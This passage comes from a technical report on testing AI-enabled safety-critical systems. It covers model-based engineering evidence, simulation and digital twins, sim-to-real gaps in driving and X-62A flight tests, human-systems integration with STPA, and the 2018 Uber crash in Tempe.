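Engineers have claimed benefits for MBSE for many years, mostly for ordinary systems. *Value and benefits of model-based systems engineering (MBSE)* (2021), a systematic review of journal and conference papers, sorts these claims by their evidence. Two thirds of the claimed benefits were only "perceived", meaning the papers gave no evidence for them. Others rested on informal observation or citations of other work. Only two papers reported a measured benefit, and the review calls the evidence inconclusive. Henderson, McDermott and colleagues (2023) likewise write in *Towards Developing Metrics to Evaluate Digital Engineering*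 that little work has shown empirically that MBSE provides value.

Carroll and Malins found more figures in an earlier review for Sandia National Laboratories. Of the industry case studies they collected from defence, space and similar fields, 21 had figures on cost and schedule and 67 had no metrics. These figures can help a manager decide whether to pay for the tools and training. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a project can finish early without having found more of its hazards, and companies are more likely to publish their successes.

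A typical informal observation comes from Mars Sample Return, a joint American and European project. *Digital requirements engineering with an INCOSE-derived SysML meta-model* (2024) reports that the team wrote better requirements and could trace the most important ones through several levels of the design. This is believable, since the team used a common template and the tool drew the links. But no second team did the same work with documents instead of a model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

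There is even less evidence for learned components. Pomales and colleagues left measuring how useful each of their recommendations is to testers for future work. Raedler and colleagues ran a study in which six computer scientists and six mechanical engineers explained a diagram, changed a file type and added a processing step. The participants then rated the method's usability at between 71 and 77 out of 100 on average. This suggests that engineers without much programming experience can use the notation, but the participants were not looking for defects. None of these projects reports a case in which the system model exposed a defect in a learned component.

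A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could describe the same car with automatic braking to two groups, using documents for one and a linked model for the other. They could then retrain the detector and count how many of the necessary retests each group identifies. They could also plant a few mismatches between the components' specifications and count how many each group finds.

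### Behaviour that nobody has specified

Even a group that did well in such an experiment would not have found the person in the dark coat. The model of the braking car contains the detector, its requirement and its connections, but not the fact that the network gives a dark shape on an unlit road a score of 0.3, because no engineer chose that score. Engineers model a conventional part's behaviour by writing down what they designed, but for a learned component they can write down only what they want it to do and what they have seen it do in tests.

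A formal notation can also make a vague requirement look more precise than it is. Gebreyohannes and colleagues used SysML to design a simulator-based tool for testing autonomous vehicles, and one of their requirements is that the simulator "shall simulate a wide variety of mission scenarios". The requirement has a number, a place in the hierarchy and links to other requirements, but no tester could say whether 50 scenarios would satisfy it. A vague requirement such as "detect pedestrians" would fit into a SysML model just as easily. Pomales and colleagues write that modelling an AI-enabled system does not remove the need to test its behaviour rigorously.

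The model becomes useful again once a test has revealed the detector's weakness in poor light. An engineer can add to the model the lowest light level at which the detector has proved reliable, then follow the links to the parts of the design that have to change and the tests that have to be added.

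## What can simulations and digital twins show about a learned component?

A physical test of the pedestrian detector in poor light requires a dark road, a dummy, a car and a crew. In a simulator, engineers can run thousands of such tests overnight. Customers' everyday driving on dark roads provides further evidence. Digital engineering connects these sources by keeping the system model, the simulators, the test results and the data from vehicles in service as one shared record, which the Department of Defense calls an "authoritative source of truth".

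Engineers call the links through this record a digital thread. Suppose a driver brakes hard for someone on an unlit road while the detector's list is empty. The car stores the event, as its STPA required, along with the car's speed, the light level and the network version. An engineer follows the thread from the event to the detector's requirement and tests and finds that nobody tested this version in such dim light. The engineer rebuilds the event in the simulator, varies the person's clothing and distance to see how widely the detector fails, and adds the worst variants to the tests for the next version.

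The Department of Defense wants this kind of testing to be a continuum that begins before the design is settled and continues after delivery. That suits a learned component, which developers keep retraining, but the Department describes an aim and gives no results. The digital thread also holds only what somebody recorded. For example, if the driver and the detector both miss a pedestrian who steps clear in time, the car stores no record of the event.

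### What a twin adds to a simulation

A simulation is any program that calculates how a system would behave. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular system, kept up to date with data from it. A simulation of the braking car might assume that the brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, as they do in a new car. A digital twin of one customer's car would use the braking measured on that car. If worn brakes had reduced the figure to 6.2, the twin would show that the car can no longer stop from 25 mph within the detector's 15-metre range.

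People use the term "digital twin" loosely. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built what they call a digital twin of a Californian test track from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. It reproduces the bumps and cracks in the road, but the paper doesn't describe any way of updating it as the track changes, so it is closer to a very detailed simulation.

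Engineers can run a car's actual neural network in a simulator, but they have to imitate everything else, including the network's inputs. Camera images are harder to imitate than a mechanical fault such as worn brakes, which can be represented by one number. An image of a dark street contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and nobody knows which of them the network relies on.

### Mixing real and simulated parts

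Engineers can avoid imitating some parts by using the real ones. For the braking car, the usual setups are:

| Setup | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Driving software, including the network | Computer, car, camera pictures, street |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and the car's own computer | Car, camera pictures, street |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Software, computer and moving car | Camera pictures, street |
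| Mixed reality | All of these, plus the camera and the street | A pedestrian drawn into the camera's pictures |
| Track test | Everything except the pedestrian, who is a dummy | Nothing |

The labels are only a rough guide. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn that the labels do not show which parts of a test are real, and they classify each part separately.

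Military testers classify the elements of a test as live, virtual or constructive. Live elements are real people using real equipment, virtual elements are real people in simulators, and constructive elements are forces that a computer generates and controls. One test might connect a fighter in the air, a pilot in a simulator on the ground and a computer-generated missile. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends tests that mix these elements, along with extensive simulation.

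### Why the loop has to be closed

In all these setups, the component's output affects what it receives next, which testers call a closed loop. Replaying a recording is an open loop, because the next picture is the same whatever the component does.

A recorded drive cannot show whether a steering network would correct a small error or make it worse. If testers play the network a video from a car that a person drove down the middle of the lane, and the network chooses a course half a degree off, the next frame still shows the car in the middle. The testers therefore see a small, steady error. On a real road at 25 mph, that error would move the car sideways by about 10 centimetres a second. After ten seconds the car would be a metre off, and its camera would view the lane from an angle that the network's training pictures may hardly include, which could make the network's mistakes grow.

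A detector's errors also change its later inputs, though less than a steering network's do. If it reports a pedestrian late, the car brakes late, and the camera takes its next pictures from closer up, with the car's nose dipped. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites several studies in which tests on recordings and closed-loop tests found different inputs that cause failures.

### Searching for rare failures

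A simulator is fast, but most simulated encounters are as uneventful as real ones. Testers therefore choose what to simulate.

In domain randomization, engineers list the conditions they are unsure of, such as tyre grip, sensor delay and brightness, and give each a range of values. The simulator draws new values from these ranges at the start of every run. Developers mostly use this in training, to keep a controller from depending on one version of the simulated physics. Testers can use the same method on a finished controller to look for combinations of values that make it fail. The method is easy to run many times, but it covers only the listed conditions and ranges, and random draws seldom produce a rare failure.

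Boundary search looks for the conditions at which a component goes from passing to failing. For the RL-STPA drone, that boundary lay between wind speeds of 4.5 and 9 metres per second. A tester would try 6.75 next, then 7.9 if the drone passed or 5.6 if it failed. Four such steps would locate the boundary to within about 0.3 metres per second, but each step would need many flights because results can vary at the same wind speed.

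Halving works when a single edge separates passing from failing tests. Fremont and colleagues simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the stop lasted. In about 2 percent of the 1,294 variants, the car came too close to the pedestrian. Most of these variants formed one cluster, but others lay well away from it, and they saw no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed. With a learned component, it is therefore safer to sample widely first and then locate the edges more precisely.

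### Estimating how often the failures occur

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous cases and still estimate how often the car would fail on real roads, by giving each run a weight. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* on real roads, and *q*(*x*) the probability with which the tester simulates it. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not. After *n* runs, the estimated failure rate is

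$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose that one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 involves a dark coat on an unlit road, and that the tester makes half of the simulated encounters like this. (The figures are invented.)

| Encounter | Share on the road | Share in the simulator | Weight | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat, unlit road | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 | 50 |
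| Any other | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The estimate is (50 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 1,000 = 0.0001, or one collision in 10,000 encounters, with a standard error of about 14 percent of that figure. If the tester had simulated encounters in their real proportions, they would have needed more than 500,000 runs to reach the same precision.

The calculated error is trustworthy only if the tester has put the extra runs where the failures are, so this method does not always avoid the need for a very large number of clean trials. That is a serious limitation for a component that may fail at scattered points. A single collision among the ordinary encounters would have raised the estimate to about 1 in 480. Even 500 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.6 percent in ordinary encounters, which is 60 times the overall estimate.

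The estimate also depends on how common dark coats are. If they turn up in one encounter in 500, the estimate doubles. Data from cars in service can supply this frequency, which is a good reason to connect those cars to the simulator. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) used models of the probability of failure per scenario to compare testing in selected scenarios with driving more miles. Neither approach was better in all conditions.

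### How often do simulated failures happen in reality?

All of these methods measure failures in the simulator. The simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which gives testers false confidence, or produce false alarms, which are failures that would not happen in reality.

Fremont and colleagues measured both with a full-size car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo. They tested seven variants of their right-turn scenario on the track, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the dummy.

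| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 variants) | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe (5 variants) | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests. Variants picked at random would mostly have produced safe runs, and eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day to complete about 25 runs. The results are much weaker evidence that a simulated pass can be trusted. With 1 unsafe run in 15, the true rate could be as high as 28 percent even if the runs were independent, and they came from only five variants.

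Only one of the runs that passed in simulation was unsafe on the track. The car had kept 5.85 metres away from the pedestrian in simulation, but it came within 1.94 metres on the track. Another variant, which Fremont and colleagues had classed as robustly safe, had a smaller simulated distance of 5.45 metres. They had treated the 5.85-metre variant as marginal because similar variants failed, and those failures were a better sign of danger than its simulated distance.

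They also traced the six unsafe runs to their probable causes. In the collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four other runs the planner was at fault, for example by switching between giving way and driving on. In the remaining run, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. When they fed the measured timings of four track runs back into the simulator, the simulated paths still differed from the track paths by 5 to 11 on a scale that combines metres and seconds. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

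A newer experiment isolates the part of the simulation that causes the trouble. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeated the runs in three of the setups described above. One controller was a neural network that steered from camera pictures. The other used a conventional program to pick out obstacles from depth measurements. These are the failures, meaning collisions or departures from the lane:

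| Controller and course | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth program, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator made the network look worse than it was on one course and better than it was on another, so adding a fixed safety margin could not correct the results. The network had been trained on real images, so its errors on rendered ones are not surprising. The real car failed in the unfamiliar room because the scenery had changed, and the simulated background probably did not reproduce that change.

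Simulated movement was inaccurate too, but it mattered less than what the controllers perceived. The simulated car turned left in a circle 45 percent tighter than the real one, perhaps because someone had calibrated it on right turns. Putting the real car in the loop fixed the movement, but the network still failed every run on the bend. Drawing the obstacles into real camera pictures made the failures consistent with those in reality. The researchers also gave the depth program the true positions of the obstacles, and it then completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track.

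The samples are so small that, taken row by row, only the difference between 5 failures and none is too large to put down to chance. Driving a model car in a laboratory also differs greatly from driving on a street. But the direction of the results agrees with earlier work. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which also used a scaled-down car, found network failures that appeared only in the real world. This suggests that when real tests are limited, they could start with the scenarios that the network passed in simulation but was least certain about.

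Mixed reality looks like the best compromise, but it needs the real car and the real room, so testers cannot use it for millions of runs.

### Validating a simulator for one use

The model-car results also show that a simulator can't be validated once and for all, because it can be good enough for one component and question but useless for another. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator was wrong about the camera network but right about the depth program, which completed every run both in simulation and in the real room.

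Engineers therefore start from the decision they want to make. For the braking car, it might be whether a new version of the detector may go to customers, on the claim that the car stops from 25 mph for a pedestrian on a dry, unlit road. They then:

1. choose scenarios from that domain, including some close to the edge between stopping and hitting;
2. run the same software in each scenario in the simulator and on the track, with the same criterion for passing;
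3. count the four possible outcomes, keeping simulated passes that fail on the track separate from simulated failures that pass;
4. compare both error rates with limits they set beforehand, with a stricter limit for false confidence if a missed failure could kill someone.

This takes a lot of track time. Even if 59 scenarios pass in the simulator and all 59 pass on the track, 5 percent of the scenarios that pass in the simulator could still fail on the track. Retraining the detector also weakens the result, because the new version may respond differently to rendered images.

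Most published work does not go this far. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 132 compared simulation directly with matching real data or runs. But 107 measured differences in sensor data or perception, while only 34 measured a safety outcome such as collisions. More realistic images may not change how the car brakes, and a small timing error may turn a near miss into a collision. Only three studies measured all four of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and the survey could not establish whether even those three traced effects from each to the next.

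### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The best-known learned controllers to move from simulation to a full-size aircraft have flown on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for testing. Teams trained these agents to dogfight in the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the teams tested the agents with simulated aircraft and then with real hardware in the loop. The 21 flights followed between December 2022 and September 2023.

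After the early flights, the programme manager said that the team had met no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results" (DARPA, 2023). DefenseScoop noted that the agency did not disclose the differences. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials were still talking about gaps between simulated and real tests a year later. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, but the total does not show how many changes corrected errors in the simulator.

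The team built up to real-world dogfights gradually. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) describes defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16, then offensive ones, then nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent but never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that a careful team can test a learned controller in the air, but little evidence of how well the simulator predicted the flights.

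A later project, Have Remy, focused on the move from simulation to flight. In 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that dodge missiles. Aerospace America reports that the company trained dozens of agents in simplified, randomized simulations and moved the best to more detailed ones. At least five agents flew on the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

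Participants said the agents mostly flew as expected, for example by rolling upside down and pulling. But to go left, an agent once banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Nobody has published whether it did the same in the simulator. If it did, the simulator was accurate and the people watching had overlooked or not tried that case; otherwise, the agent behaved differently in real air.

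Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points, but gives no figure for how closely the flights matched the simulations. More usefully, it claims that engineers could recreate an agent's in-flight behavior in the simulator, then correct and retest the agent within hours. This is an example of the digital thread, with flight data used to improve the next round of simulation.

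The aircraft and the air around it changed between simulator and flight, but the missile was simulated in both, and the agent received data about it without having to find it with a sensor. The flights therefore tested the part of the gap between simulation and reality that had mattered less for the model car. The Test Pilot School began testing the other part, sensing, in April 2026. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes agents that used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft, which Lockheed Martin (2026) identifies as a real T-38 jet. Neither account reports how many intercepts failed, or how the agents flew differently than they had with simulated targets.

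## How are the people who work with the component brought into the test?

The X-62A always flew with safety pilots who could disconnect the learned agent. Most other AI-enabled systems also leave part of the work to a person, such as a driver, a radiographer or an operator at a screen. Human-systems integration means designing and testing a system together with the people who operate, maintain and supervise it. A learned component can pass every test when tested without them and still fail in use because of how they respond to it.

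People who work with the component may rely on it too little, like soldiers who stop putting on masks after too many false alarms, or too much, like drivers who brake late because they expect the emergency brake to do it for them.

People also misread what state a machine is in. Thomas (2018) gives a non-AI example, a car's gear lever that springs back to the same position after every shift, so its position does not show which gear the car is in. The US road safety regulator found that it "provides poor tactile and visual feedback", which makes drivers more likely to select a gear they did not intend.

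Finally, people may take over too late. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a newsletter article about cars that drive while a person supervises, says that people need a fraction of a second to start responding in the best case and tens of seconds in complicated situations. At 25 mph, a car covers 112 metres in ten seconds.

### The driver as a controller

Standard STPA treats a driver as a controller with a process model and uses the same generic diagram as for a brake computer. It prompts analysts to ask which conditions might lead a person into an error, but gives them little help explaining why the error might seem sensible at the time. *Engineering for humans*, France's 2017 MIT thesis, extends the method to provide that help.

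Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, show an earlier version that France helped to develop with General Motors. They start from the unsafe control action that the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer fails to react to an obstacle. The analyst then looks for causes in each part of the driver's thinking:

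| Part of the driver's thinking | What might have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Belief about the system's state | The driver thinks the parking assistant is on, but it has switched itself off |
| Belief about its behaviour | The driver expects it to brake for the obstacle |
| Belief about the surroundings | The driver has not seen the obstacle, or does not realize that it is in the car's path |
| Updating of beliefs | The driver missed the signal that the assistant had switched off, or did not understand it |
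| Choice of action | The driver does not know the brake pedal works while the assistant is on, tries to switch the assistant off instead, or is still waiting for it to react |

The bottom row is probably the most useful, because it covers drivers who have all the right information about the obstacle and the assistant. A louder obstacle warning would not help someone who believes the pedal is disconnected.

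Green and colleagues counted the unsafe control actions in four designs, each of which automates more of the parking:

| What the car does | Driver's unsafe actions | Computer's unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Steers | 42 | 5 |
| Also brakes | 41 | 13 |
| Also accelerates and changes gear | 38 | 28 |
| Also watches for obstacles | 44 | 28 |

The number of unsafe actions in the driver's column hardly changes as the car does more, but the actions themselves change. Of the driver's 44 unsafe actions in the most automated design, 12 do not appear in the design before it, so testers can't simply reuse their tests of the driver's part in one design for the next. These counts do not measure risk, since an analyst could split one action into three.

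The method applies to aircraft as well as cars. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied it to how pilots control pitch while recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447.

### One handover, step by step

In an invented example, a later version of the braking car can also steer and control its speed. Its designers have validated the detector only on lit streets, so when a sensor detects too little light, the car sounds a chime and prompts the driver to take over. The car releases control as soon as it detects a hand on the wheel.

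One evening, the car passes the last street lamp at 25 mph while the driver is reading a message. The chime sounds, and the driver puts a hand on the wheel but keeps reading. The car then releases control while someone in a dark coat is standing in the lane.

The unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake for a pedestrian after the car has released control. To explain it, the analyst examines each controller's model of who was driving. The car's process model contained "driver in control" because the wheel sensor had detected a hand. The driver thought the car was still driving, because the chime it sounded when releasing control is the same one it uses on lit streets to remind drivers to hold the wheel. Each therefore left the other to watch for pedestrians, although the sensor, the chime and the driver's hand all did what the designers expected.

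If it takes the driver five seconds to realize what the chime meant, the car travels 56 metres with nobody reliably watching the road. A warning triggered by the pedestrian would come much too late, because the detector's proven range in that light is only 10 metres. The analysis therefore leads to constraints on the handover itself:

- The car must not treat a hand on the wheel as proof that the driver has taken over. It must wait for a deliberate action, such as pressing a button after looking at the road.
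- Until then, it must keep control and slow to 20 mph, the highest speed at which it can stop within 10 metres.
- The request to take over must sound different from the reminder to hold the wheel.

A tester can check the second constraint on a track without any volunteers. Checking the others requires ordinary drivers who do not know when the chime will sound. The tester would record where each driver was looking when pressing the button, then ask who the driver thought was responsible for braking.

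### When controllers share the work

*A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* criticizes methods like France's for putting the human at the top of the control structure. This arrangement suits an operator supervising an industrial plant, but in a car the driver may be steering while the computer controls the speed, so neither is above the other.

Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, adds steps to STPA for controllers whose decisions depend on each other. Analysts check nine elements of coordination and four ways it can be flawed. Johnson applied the method to flying drones alongside military and civil aircraft, and identified hazardous scenarios and made recommendations beyond those in the official hazard analysis. A companion method for investigating accidents, applied to friendly fire by a Patriot missile battery during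 the Iraq war in 2003, also identified influences beyond those in the official investigations.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) examines combinations of commands from several controllers, including gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The 56 metres of dark road in the handover are an example of a gap. The number of combinations grows quickly (ten commands, each given or not, can combine in 1,024 ways), so Kopeikin uses an algorithm that starts with abstract groups of commands. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying as a team, the method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

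Johnson and Kopeikin both compared their own methods with earlier work that used other methods, so some of the extra findings may be due to a fresh and motivated analyst rather than the methods themselves. The methods also take time. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, spent 54 hours modelling one analysis of a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one. The time per item grew in the later steps, which they attributed to the need for more creativity and knowledge of the system.

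### Approving, supervising or absent

The person's role determines what a tester must arrange. If a person must approve every action, the tester needs to know how often that person approves a wrong one. Suppose a component makes 1,000 proposals and 10 of them are wrong. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99 percent of the time, so the tester learns almost nothing from overall accuracy. The tester can include more wrong proposals to better estimate how often people approve them, but then people become more suspicious than they would be at work.

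A supervisor has nothing to do most of the time, so the test has to be long and dull before anything goes wrong. It works properly only once per person, because someone who has just experienced a failure will watch for another. By the arithmetic for clean trials, showing that at least 95 percent of drivers take over in time would require 59 different drivers who all do so, rather than 59 trials with one driver.

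An update to a component can change a person's role from approving its actions to supervising them. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a British evidence review, describes cars that steer and control their speed for long periods. In some of these cars, the driver has to start or confirm a manoeuvre such as changing lanes, while others can start it on their own. The driver's legal responsibility is the same in both, but a test in which drivers confirmed each lane change does not show whether they would notice a bad one that the car started on its own.

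The Department of Defense warns that when no operator is present, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The tester has to identify the unwritten tasks the operator used to do, such as slowing down because a street looked strange, and check that something else now does them. Other people are still part of the system, including pedestrians who try to guess what a driverless car will do and mechanics who clean its sensors.

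### Measuring awareness, workload, trust and takeover

The Department of Defense calls its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together "not yet comprehensive or mature". These are the ones testers use most:

| Measure | How testers take it | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness: knowing what is nearby, what it means and what will happen next | They freeze a simulator, blank the displays and ask questions such as "Where is the nearest pedestrian?" | The freeze interrupts the task, the answers depend on memory, and people learn what to look for |
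| Workload: how much of a person's capacity the task takes up | After the task, people rate its mental and physical demands, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance on NASA's Task Load Index | People use the scales differently, and one rating can hide a short period of overload |
| Calibrated trust: relying on a component only as far as its reliability justifies | They combine a questionnaire with a record of when people accept or override its output | People may not act as they answer, and they may accept an output because they are busy |
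| Takeover time | They time the interval from the warning to the first steering or braking input | A quick movement does not show that the person has understood the situation |

An overall acceptance rate can make an operator's trust look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a component is right in 180 cases out of 200, and an operator accepts 171 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. (These figures and the takeover times below are invented.) The operator has accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers, but the overall acceptance rate is 92.5 percent, which is close to the component's accuracy of 90 percent. Testers should therefore report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

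Averages are misleading for takeover times too. If half of drivers respond within 2.5 seconds but the slowest 5 percent need at least 8, a car at 25 mph travels 28 metres before a typical driver responds and at least 89 metres before a slow one does. A designer who allowed only 28 metres would leave one driver in twenty with far too little distance to respond.

A bored supervisor may rate the task as easy and miss the failure, so a low workload rating is not necessarily a good sign. Taking several measures in the same test helps. For instance, a quick takeover followed by a wrong answer about the nearest pedestrian suggests that the driver grabbed the wheel without understanding why it was necessary.

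### A robot that holds the patient

These measures concern whoever is at the controls, but other decisions about people also affect safety. The Pentagon's policy on human-systems integration divides the subject into seven domains:

- manpower, or how many people the system needs;
- personnel, or what abilities they must have;
- training;
- human factors engineering, which includes displays and controls;
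- safety and occupational health;
- habitability, or living and working conditions;
- force protection and survivability, which concern protecting people from attack and accidents.

A remedy available in one domain may be unavailable in another. For example, a military pilot can train for months with a learned agent. But Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* that a patient who needs a robot's help with breast screening will meet it only once every three years.

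Stefanakos and colleagues' prototype robot, MammoBot, is for people who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions that a breast X-ray requires. Radiographers cannot hold these patients in place because of the radiation, so two robot arms do it, guided by force sensors and by software that works out the patient's posture from thermal camera images. The researchers mapped the procedure with radiographers, engineers and people with relevant disabilities, then analysed it in two ways.

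Analysts used SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer systems, to look for technical and procedural faults. For each action or decision in the procedure, they asked what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. The results table lists 77 deviations, 33 of them rated "high" hazard. In one, speech recognition fails to pick up a request to stop, so the robot's arms keep moving. The remedy is to provide several ways to stop the robot, including at least one that doesn't depend on the ordinary interface.

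The STPA covered only the actions of the radiographer and the patient. It identified 35 unsafe control actions and seven common user errors, such as trusting the automation too much. A radiographer might accept the detected posture before the patient has stopped moving, or a patient might be unable to say that they are in pain. These findings led to checks on the patient's wellbeing before every exposure, and to a rule that the robot must always show whether it or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next step.

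Stefanakos and colleagues traced each change in the robot's requirements to the analysis behind it:

| Source of the change | Existing requirements revised | New requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD only | 10 | 3 |
| STPA only | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 2 |

According to the study, many hazards would probably have stayed hidden if the researchers had used either method alone. The table is weak evidence for this, because they had divided the work between the methods in advance. SHARD also identified several human errors, including a rushed confirmation that the patient is well. The study does show that a team can trace a finding about people to a requirement that engineers can test.

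Treating the patient as a controller is also sometimes awkward. A patient who says "stop" is giving a command, but one of the unsafe control actions is an involuntary movement during the X-ray. In that case, the patient is part of the process the robot is supposed to control, and the useful question is whether the robot detects the movement in time.

Some of the remedies need testing as much as the original design. One new requirement is that the arms go into a low-force, relaxed state after any fault or interruption. But the SHARD table rates withdrawing support while the patient still depends on it as a high hazard, and the robot is meant for patients who need that support. Other remedies add confirmations, although the analysis lists alert fatigue as a cause of error. Stefanakos and colleagues have not yet tried the revised design with users, and they describe the requirements as a starting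 point for verification rather than proof of safety.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. One Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

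| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the SUV's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle again, now fully in the path, and holds back from braking for one second |
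| 0.2 | It sounds a warning and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and with the brakes and half-second delay of the earlier example, it could have stopped in about 38 metres, a distance it covered in just under two seconds at that speed. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system also discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

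Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or find a way around it, or the operator could take control. The system did not warn the operator until the second was over. By then, braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the system slowed the car gradually and left any further action to the operator. The engineers had not designed it to brake as hard as possible just to reduce the impact.

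Uber had also turned off Volvo's own emergency brake whenever Uber's automated system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the Volvo brake switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three.

The operator had been looking at a mobile phone on and off throughout the trip and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

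They also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on a weak safety culture. The cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and another to monitor the system. Uber removed the second person about five months before the crash. In human-systems integration terms, this was a manpower decision that made Uber more dependent on one person's attention. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, which would have shown whether that person was paying attention.

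A track test with a dummy might well have missed the danger, because a test driver who knew about the dummy would have braked and the one-second delay would have looked harmless. To find the problem by testing, Uber would have needed to observe operators late in a long, uneventful shift. An STPA might have revealed it sooner, because an analyst who asked how the operator would know to brake during that second would have found that the system gave the operator no feedback.

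The investigators also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. They recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators before it lets them test on public roads.

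## What do regulators and military buyers ask for?

Official documents about testing learned components differ in how binding they are. A law binds everyone within its scope. A Department of Defense manual binds the department's own organisations and reaches a manufacturer only through its contract. A technical standard is voluntary until a regulator or buyer insists on it, even if it uses the word "shall". A guidebook is advice. Recommendations from federal crash investigators are not binding either, so those who investigated the Tempe crash could not compel Arizona to follow theirs. None of the documents described below requires STPA.

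### The manual for US weapons testers

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing, in which the government checks whether a system works in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which concerns how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

Suppose the Army buys a truck with the pedestrian detector from the earlier examples. Under the manual:

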